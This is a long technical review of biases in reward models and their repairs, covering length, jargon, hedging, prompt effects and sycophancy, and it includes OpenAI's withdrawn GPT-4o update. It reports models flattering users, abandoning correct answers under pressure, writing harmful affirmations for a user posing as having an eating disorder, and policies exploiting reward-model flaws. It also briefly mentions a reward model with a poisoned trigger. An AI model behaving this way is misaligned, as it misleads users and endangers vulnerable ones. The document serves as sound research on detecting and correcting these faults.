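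Adding the same constant to both scores in a pair doesn't change the loss, so the reward model can give all the articles a high score and all the advertisements a low one. This offset would be harmless if it depended only on the prompt, but the reward model processes the prompt and response as one text and may tie the offset to the response's format. Then, during reinforcement learning, a policy that answers a request for an advertisement with an article would receive the article's high score. Measuring accuracy on the original pairs, or swapping their prompts, would not reveal the problem, because both responses in each pair share a format.

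Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompts and responses in 20 formats and used it to train a reward model from Llama 2 7B. They then had GPT-4 respond in five formats to a prompt asking for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The reward model scored a technical article highest, at −3.01, just ahead of the advertisement at −3.15. The other three scored −7.50 or lower. But when the prompt asked for a journal entry about stargazing, the same model ranked the technical article last of five. The technical article's advantage therefore seems to appear only under some prompts, perhaps those where an article is a plausible reply.

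The proposed correction adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the typical score of responses to a prompt from the prompt alone. An extra term in the loss keeps the actual scores close to this prediction, and the developers subtract the prediction before they train the policy. With this correction, the advertisement scored about 1.6 higher than the article. Any change in the order must come from the extra loss term, which alters the reward model during training, because the subtraction takes the same number from all five scores.

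The correction alone cut the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions from 89.66% to 73.97%, and the resulting policy scored slightly lower on MT-Bench. A version that also corrected for length raised the MT-Bench average from 3.09 to 3.67 out of 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints reduce the reward model's accuracy, and that they have no proof that it ranks responses in unusual formats correctly.

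### When the prompt's own score is useful

Subtracting a prompt's typical score is harmless when a developer only compares responses to the same prompt. But developers also use reward models to filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses from a large pool, and the subtraction changes which responses they keep. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the top 30% by score, with and without first subtracting the average score of other responses they had generated for the same prompt.

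The subtraction made the selection worse for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Without it, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The selection also got worse with two commercial models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The amount a reward model adds for a given prompt therefore carries some useful information, because some prompts get better answers than others. In a preliminary comparison, however, the researchers found no difference between models fine-tuned on the two selections.

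They also replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Scores for responses to the same original prompt still clustered together, presumably because such responses resemble one another. But the correlation between the average score for each original prompt and people's ratings of the responses to it fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The reward models had used the prompt to identify which prompts had received good answers, though the earlier prompt-swap test suggests a reward model may hardly need it to choose between two answers to the same prompt.

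## Flattery, jargon and vagueness in reward models and in GPT-4o

Swapping the prompt can show that part of a reward model's preference doesn't depend on the question, but not whether people share that preference. If annotators prefer lists and the reward model favors them about as much, it has learned a human preference, but if it favors them far more, training has amplified that preference. To tell these cases apart, people and models have to judge the same pairs of responses.

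*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (validating the user's opinions) and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

### Rewriting each answer twice

GPT-4o first answered a question, then rewrote its answer to contain more of one feature and otherwise stay the same. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite that version to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. They used two rewrites because rewriting also makes other changes, such as smoothing the phrasing or losing a detail, which a judge might react to and which should be present in both versions.

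In one example, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version says that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers made 100 such pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that state an opinion, for example that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they mostly used questions about language technology research.

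Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants in the United States and Britain. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged them, which is a weakness because they knew the study's purpose.

Even two rewrites don't isolate a feature perfectly. In the vagueness pair printed in the paper, the specific answer is prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points, so a reward model that chose the vague answer may have been responding to its layout.

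### Skew and miscalibration

Four reward models, built on versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, scored the pairs. All four had learned from the same collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, known as Skywork. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the pairs directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues summarise the results with two numbers:

skew = share of pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the feature

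miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

Ideally, miscalibration is zero and the model's skew equals people's own rate, which may be high. A model can match people's skew and still be miscalibrated. If people choose the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model chooses it in the other 50, their skews are identical but the miscalibration is 100%.

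Averaged over the five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Having more of a feature correlated −0.12 with being the people's choice on these pairs and +0.36 with being the choice of a strong reward model. So on average people mildly disliked the features and the reward model liked them, but the averages hide large differences:

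| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models did |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Structure | about the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less often |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% |

### Copied, exaggerated or misread

The reward models did copy people's preference for structure. People and reward models each chose the structured version in about nine pairs out of ten, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. Much of that agreement comes from both choosing structure so often, since two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree in only 19% of pairs. Still, the result counts against the idea that reward models invented the preference for lists.

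Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. But in the constructed pairs, people chose the jargon version only about one time in five. This is probably because jargon tends to accompany expertise in ordinary data, so annotators chose the expert answers there but disliked jargon that a rewrite added without any extra expertise. The same explanation fits length, since people often choose longer answers in ordinary data but chose the padded version in only a third of the constructed pairs.

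The reward models' skew of 47.5% for jargon is close to indifference. They had mainly failed to learn that people dislike jargon, rather than exaggerated a human preference for it, and their training data contained little evidence of that dislike.

Skew also does not by itself show that a reward model exaggerates a human preference, because it records which version scored higher but not by how much. Suppose a reward model faithfully learned a 54.4% preference for jargon as a fixed bonus. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the bonus would be only ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18. But between two answers that differ only in jargon, the model would score the jargon version higher every time, so its skew would be 100%. Distinguishing copying from exaggeration would require comparing the size of the score gap with the share of people who prefer each version, which the study does not do.

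The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The judges' higher rate may likewise reflect a strong preference for agreement or a slight one applied very consistently.

The human judgments are not very reliable either. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random would average 75% on this measure. The participants averaged 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length, so the majority verdict on any single pair depended a good deal on chance, and even an excellent model would often have contradicted it. Agreement was higher on structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

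### Repair by counterfactual pairs

The proposed repair is to train the reward models further on pairs in which only the rejected response has the feature. To make these pairs, the researchers took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response and the preference label unchanged. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs mixed in.

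Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The changes by feature, in percentage points, show where the improvement came from:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

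Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Vagueness is the one feature the researchers judged themselves, and without it the average improvement would be 3 points instead of 7.

Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy because the method can only reduce a model's preference for a feature. The reward models already favoured structure about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often, so training them to dislike these features moved them away from human preferences. Anyone using the method should first check whether the model favours a feature more often than people do.

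The repair hardly changed average scores on RewardBench. A reward model trained on the length, jargon and vagueness pairs together chose the jargon version in about 23% of pairs, close to the 21% for people, but it still chose the longer version in 45%, compared with 34% for people. The researchers did not train a policy on any repaired reward model, so the repair's effect on what users see is unknown.

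### Praise and agreement

The sycophancy feature combines praise that would fit any prompt with agreement that depends on what the user said. For example, one rewritten answer about exercise tells the user how insightful the question is. An answer agreeing that modern art is lazy, however, would contradict a user who loves modern art.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, which is echoing a user's wrong claim, from sycophantic praise, which is flattering the user excessively whether or not the claim is correct. None of the methods that train a reward model to rely more on the prompt would obviously discourage sycophantic agreement.

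Praise isn't always wrong, however, and whether it is excessive depends on the prompt. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, give the example of a five-year-old and an engineer who both solve a simple sum. Their method adds up the strength of the praise in a response and subtracts the amount the situation warrants, which rises with how far the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user:

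excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

Judged this way, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excessive praise. The rates varied greatly by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 41.9% of users' answers to moral questions but only 0.3% of their answers in chemistry. A reward for praise that ignored the prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of opinion. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled some of the responses agreed only moderately with each other and less with the researchers.

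### Whether people reward agreement

The idea that human feedback teaches models to agree with users predates the wide use of chat models, but the best-known evidence for it comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. When the user objected to an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

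Sharma and colleagues then had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs on 23 features and used the labels to predict the annotators' choices. Each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by no more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen.

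They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement above a correction that explained the error 45% of the time. These endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts, so the results show how the reward model scores unusually persuasive flattery more than how it scores ordinary responses. Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy, while best-of-N selection reduced others.

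More recent work suggests that annotators are less to blame for flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. This gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right. For correct factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

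Most of that preference is sensible, but a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. If users are usually right in the data, rewarding agreement fits the labels nearly as well as rewarding truth. The human preference is not always sensible either. When users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

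### How training strengthens agreement

A small preference for agreement in the labels can still have a large effect on a policy. The earlier example with lists assumed that the rest of the score had the same distribution in responses with and without a list. Shapira and colleagues give the general rule. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting responses)

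The averages are of e^(r/β), not of the scores r, so a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 98% of responses that agree with the user score 0 and the other 2%, which are unusually charming, score 1.5. Corrections then have the higher average score, 0.1 against 0.03. If the starting model agrees with the user's error 10% of the time, training at β = 1 lowers that rate slightly, to 9.7%. At β = 0.2, the charming 2% dominate the average of e^(r/β), and the rate rises to 71%. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained policy, would wrongly conclude that the reward model was safe.

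Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that keeps agreement from rising, which subtracts β times the logarithm of the ratio above from the score of every agreeing response. They did not test it. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement with false claims, and a policy could also learn to exploit that detector's errors.

The preference for agreement need not come from people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for an LLM judge that was to value qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony. Nobody mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained small Llama models with 20 such sets of instructions, and with 20 opposite sets that played down the same qualities. After 1,000 steps, the models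 trained to value these qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 points, and was still growing. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy. Among randomly picked qualities, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

Constructed preference pairs can have the same effect. Some pairs used to train Olmo 3, for example, contain one response from a large Qwen 3 model and one from a very small one. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model abandoned the right answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Yet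 they found no example in the data of a model giving way to a mistaken user.

The Bradley–Terry formula suggests how this could happen. For pairs like these, the score that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln( probability that the large model writes y / probability that the small model writes y )

This score rewards anything that the large model is more likely to do than the small one, even in situations that the pairs never cover. Qwen 3 32B gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's responses won, the trained model's rate of giving way fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted the trained model's rate fairly well. Larger models tended to be both better and more sycophantic, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of sycophancy and quality.

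Language models show some deference before any preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. The models trained only to continue text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. They mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, whereas every version with later training backed down more often. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency to back down appeared during instruction fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it. Preference training can therefore increase deference, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on the recipe.

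### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, began withdrawing it three days later, and published two accounts of what happened within a week or so.

Users complained of extravagant flattery, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them. Unlike the flattery, which could have gone to anyone, this reply depended entirely on what the user had said.

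OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response, and the weights on these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. According to OpenAI, these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

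OpenAI adds that each change had looked beneficial by itself. As an invented example of how that could be true, suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off for flattery and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. Flattery then loses 0.6 points with any one change and 0.2 with any two, but gains 0.2 with all three, so training starts to produce more of it. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

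OpenAI's standard evaluations before release generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives the model to a small share of users and compares their reactions. This test was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured the same approval that the new signal rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

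*The New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, described a firmer warning. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

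### What OpenAI established about the cause

The withdrawal is good evidence that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, since the earlier version gave what OpenAI called more balanced responses, but it does not show which change was responsible. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it was more careful, calling its explanation an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". Neither account reports a comparison with a model retrained without the thumbs signal, which would have been the direct test.

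The thumbs signal is still a plausible cause. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the response, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. Users who press a thumbs-up button rate replies to their own prompts, whereas Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers judged replies to somebody else's misconception. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly.

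Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues later placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model that OpenAI withdrew. The users were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

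The problem may be older than the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of the first signs came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. If those conversations had the same cause, a reward signal added in late April can't fully explain the problem.

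OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might catch flattery that people tire of, but users who never find out that a model gave them bad advice may remain satisfied with it.

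## Five reward models examined in 2026

Developers have known for years that reward models can favour length and flattery, and some now curate their training data against it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the known biases persist in five open reward models and looked for new biases.

Three of the five belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They share a training recipe but started from different language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from the research institute AllenAI, also started from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older model that the OpenAssistant project built on the language model DeBERTa. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork model scored 89.4% and led the public ranking at the time, while the DeBERTa model scored 26.4%, barely better than guessing.

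Most of the tests used four sets of questions with known answers: PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers), BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects). Known answers let the researchers see when a surface feature led a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one, which does more harm than a mild bias toward short answers.

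### Length after the corrections

For each GSM8K problem, the researchers had a Llama model write many solutions, then picked one correct and one incorrect. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one was padded.

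| Reward model | Chose the correct solution, concise | Chose the correct solution, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model has the classic bias toward longer text. It can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of about equal length, so its 83.7% comes from choosing the longer one. The four newer models favor shorter text, and the AllenAI model picks a shorter wrong solution almost as often as a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

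Some of the drop may be deserved, because a small model that nearly triples the length of a solution may introduce mistakes. The researchers describe checking the original solutions but not the padded ones. When each model scored 64 answers to the same open-ended question, the three newer models from Skywork still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers (average correlations of 0.07 to 0.13), and only the newer AllenAI model leaned the other way (−0.06). The Skywork models therefore seem to penalise padding in mathematical solutions rather than length in general, which is reasonable unless the penalty outweighs correctness.

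### Hedging and the order of options

To test how reward models score hedged answers, Fein and colleagues compared answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with the same answers stated outright. They think a reward model with accurate knowledge of the subject should rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers.

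When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. It fell by 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and by 22.6 to 30.6 for the others. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the Llama-based Skywork model chose a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one 26.5% of the time. Given hedged and unhedged versions of the same wrong answer, it chose the hedged one 0.7% of the time. The AllenAI model was a clear exception on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in 62.6% of cases.

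A preference for unhedged statements is sensible when the statements are true, but wrong answers get the bonus too, and it is large enough to outweigh correctness. A policy trained against such a reward model would be rewarded for sounding sure of everything.

The researchers also varied the order of the options in the question. In the multiple-choice format, they moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across positions. On GSM8K, it was 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the others. On MMLU, it was only 0.8 to 5.3 points for the newer models. In a second format, the question listed the options in a sentence, with the correct one first or last. The Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24.3 points between these two positions. The DeBERTa model favoured options at the end of the list,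 and the newer models favoured those at the beginning.

These two formats expose different faults. A multiple-choice response names a letter, so a preference for responses that say "A" would be prompt-irrelevant. In the sentence format, the response is identical in both cases and only the prompt changes. The reward model's score there depends on a part of the prompt that should make no difference.

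### Agreement and writing style

To test for agreement with the user, the researchers kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models preferred it in 24% (Skywork with Qwen3 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. The AllenAI model did so in 58% of cases, despite its good benchmark scores. When the suggestion was right, the four newer models preferred the right answer in 84 to 99.6% of cases.

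The test for writing style asks whether a reward model favours text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and had ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families compute how probable each response was. For a language model m, they calculated

relative fit to m = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same figure under the other nine models)

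Subtracting the median removes the effect of text that every language model finds probable. They then correlated this relative fit with the reward.

The correlations were weak on average (mean absolute value 0.08 to 0.12), but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The Skywork models gave lower scores to text resembling Llama 2's output, while the DeBERTa model gave it higher scores. The reward model built on Qwen3 0.6B gave slightly lower scores to text in that model's style (−0.05), so a preference for the style of the model they were built on doesn't explain the pattern.

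This evidence for a bias is weaker than the evidence on length or hedging. Qwen2.5 7B may write better answers than most of the other nine models, in which case a good reward model should prefer text like Qwen's. The researchers also pooled responses to different prompts, so part of each correlation may reflect differences between prompts, which don't affect training.

### Subtracting a direction

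A reward model's final layer computes its score from an activation, a list of numbers representing the prompt and response. Fein and colleagues look for the direction in which activations move when a response gains an unwanted feature, and remove that movement before the activation reaches the final layer. The method requires no retraining.

They first collect examples with the feature, such as padded solutions, and matching examples without it. The direction p is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, scaled to length 1:

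p = (mean with feature − mean without) / ‖mean with feature − mean without‖

For any new response with activation h, they subtract the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Here p · h is the sum of the products of matching entries, which measures how far h extends along p. The strength α is 1 in nearly all the experiments, which completely removes the part of h that lies along p.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) for padded solutions and (1, 1) for concise ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). If the final layer computes the score as the first number minus twice the second, a step of length 1 along p changes the score by 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so this reward model penalises padding.

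| Solution | Activation h | p · h | Score before | h′ | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (1.6, −0.2) | 0.8 | 2.0 | (1.12, −0.84) | 2.8 |
| Correct, padded | (4, 3) | 4.8 | −2.0 | (1.12, −0.84) | 2.8 |
| Wrong, concise | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.0 | (0.4, −0.3) | 1.0 |

Before the subtraction, the wrong solution scores higher than the padded correct one. Afterwards, both correct solutions score 2.8 and the wrong one scores 1.0. The subtraction works whether the reward model had rewarded or penalised the feature, so the same procedure works on the DeBERTa model and the newer ones.

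When the final layer is linear, as in this example, the repair changes the score by a fixed amount for each unit along p, whatever the prompt. It can therefore remove a constant bonus or penalty, but it can't adjust for whether the feature is appropriate to a particular prompt.

### What the subtraction removed

| Reward model | Chose the padded correct solution: before → after | Points lost when the correct answer was hedged: before → after |
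|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

The penalty for hedging almost disappeared, and the length bias shrank in every model, though only slightly in the Llama-based Skywork model. The newer models' accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point. Order bias was harder to remove. The variation across positions on GSM8K fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in the DeBERTa model but stayed at about 7.7 in the Llama-based Skywork model.

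Fein and colleagues then checked whether the repairs had made the reward models less accurate overall. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the repairs and 69.3% with the repairs combined. They counted any loss smaller than 5 points as acceptable, which was generous, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the public ranking. But no reward model lost more than 2.3 points under any repair.

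They also tested the length repair in best-of-N, with 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. They compared it with the method of *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which fits a curve to the relation between score and length over a batch of examples and subtracts it from the scores. Calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The length repair, which subtracts a direction, reduced the within-prompt correlation to 0.04. The answers chosen after this repair beat the original choices for four of the five reward models, though for the three Skywork models they won only about 52% of the time. For the AllenAI model they won 46% of the time, so its mild bias against long answers had apparently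 been improving its choices.

### Simple and entangled biases

Removing a direction didn't work for agreement with the user. The direction that separates agreeing from disagreeing responses is the same whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it also removes useful agreement. On BigBench, the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B gave in to wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the removal and 16.0% after it. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion helped 57.0% of the time before the removal and 16.8% after it. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model gave in more often after the removal, 88.7% of the time instead of 75.6%.

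Fein and colleagues therefore divide biases into two classes. Low-complexity biases, such as those for length, hedging and order, correspond to a simple feature that mostly lies along one direction. High-complexity biases, such as those for agreement and model style, are mixed up with signals the reward model needs. As further evidence, they trained a classifier to detect each bias from the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. For length in the AllenAI model, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.996 to 0.509, close to guessing. Even before any direction was removed, classifiers were poor at distinguishing agreement with a right user from agreement with a wrong one (0.49 to 0.77).

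The division is less clean than these figures suggest. In most of the reward models, removing one direction also brought detection of model style close to chance, much as it did for length. The researchers didn't report scores with a style direction removed, so they classed style as a resistant bias more by argument than because a repair had failed. The agreement result is more convincing because they tried the repair and measured what it made worse. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* proposes a training method for biases that simple linear corrections miss, but it requires retraining the reward model.

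### Starting from failures instead of features

Subtracting a direction requires naming the feature first. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead takes pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and changes the wording until the ranking flips, while trying to preserve the meaning. In one method, GPT-4o repeatedly rephrases the words the score is most sensitive to. Another adds a sentence calling the worse answer helpful and safe, and a warning that the better one might be harmful. The paper also puts a trigger word into the prompts of a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data.

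The added sentences would fit almost any answer, so they directly test for prompt-irrelevant preferences. They may not preserve the answer's meaning, though, because a reader might reasonably mark down an answer that warns against itself.

To detect the changes, the researchers passed the reward model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data. For the Llama-based Skywork model on Anthropic's data, a small classifier could tell rephrased pairs from original ones 94.6% of the time using the autoencoder's output, but only 50.9% of the time using the ordinary activations. Rephrasing evidently changes many small things at once, which a single direction would be unlikely to capture.

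They tried two repairs. Suppressing the features that the changes had activated lowered a Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to below 60%; that model was built on Qwen3 4B. Adding a small trained correction to the score did much less damage. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the correction restored the right ranking in 81.3% of pairs with added sentences, but in only 20.5% of rephrased pairs. It had to learn from examples of each kind of failure, so developers still need to know which failures to look for.

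### When a correction goes too far

A reward model that penalizes length under every prompt is no more responsive to the prompt than one that always rewards length. The model that penalizes length would give a full answer a lower score even if the user had asked for a detailed itinerary.

A length penalty can also push a policy towards other faults. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Llama-based Skywork reward model, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Lamparth and colleagues explain this as training pressure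 shifting from length to confidence, because hedging takes words and reward models score confident answers higher.

The loss of accuracy is clearer than its cause. Confidence rose only slightly, and the researchers didn't test whether the reward model rewarded it in these answers. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, with four runs per setting. But the reward model has other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. In an independent audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, it rewarded 10 of 17 tested changes that a strong LLM judge rated negatively, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

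Benchmark scores can't reveal whether a repair will go wrong in this way, as Lamparth and colleagues prove with a simplified model in which scores are linear and responses follow a normal distribution. If a repair removes a bonus of b per unit of length, the best policy under a KL penalty changes in average quality by

change in quality = −(b/β) × covariance of length and quality in the starting model's responses

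When b and β are both 1, quality rises by 0.5 if the covariance is −0.5 and falls by 0.5 if it is +0.5. The repaired reward model gets the same score on a benchmark of fixed responses in both cases. Developers therefore have to look at what a policy writes after training or selection against the repaired reward model, including features the repair didn't target.

A reward model also shouldn't treat long and short answers equally when the prompt calls for one of them. Lamparth and colleagues cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that two length corrections each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer. One correction balances the data by length, and the other gives length its own output, as *ODIN* does.

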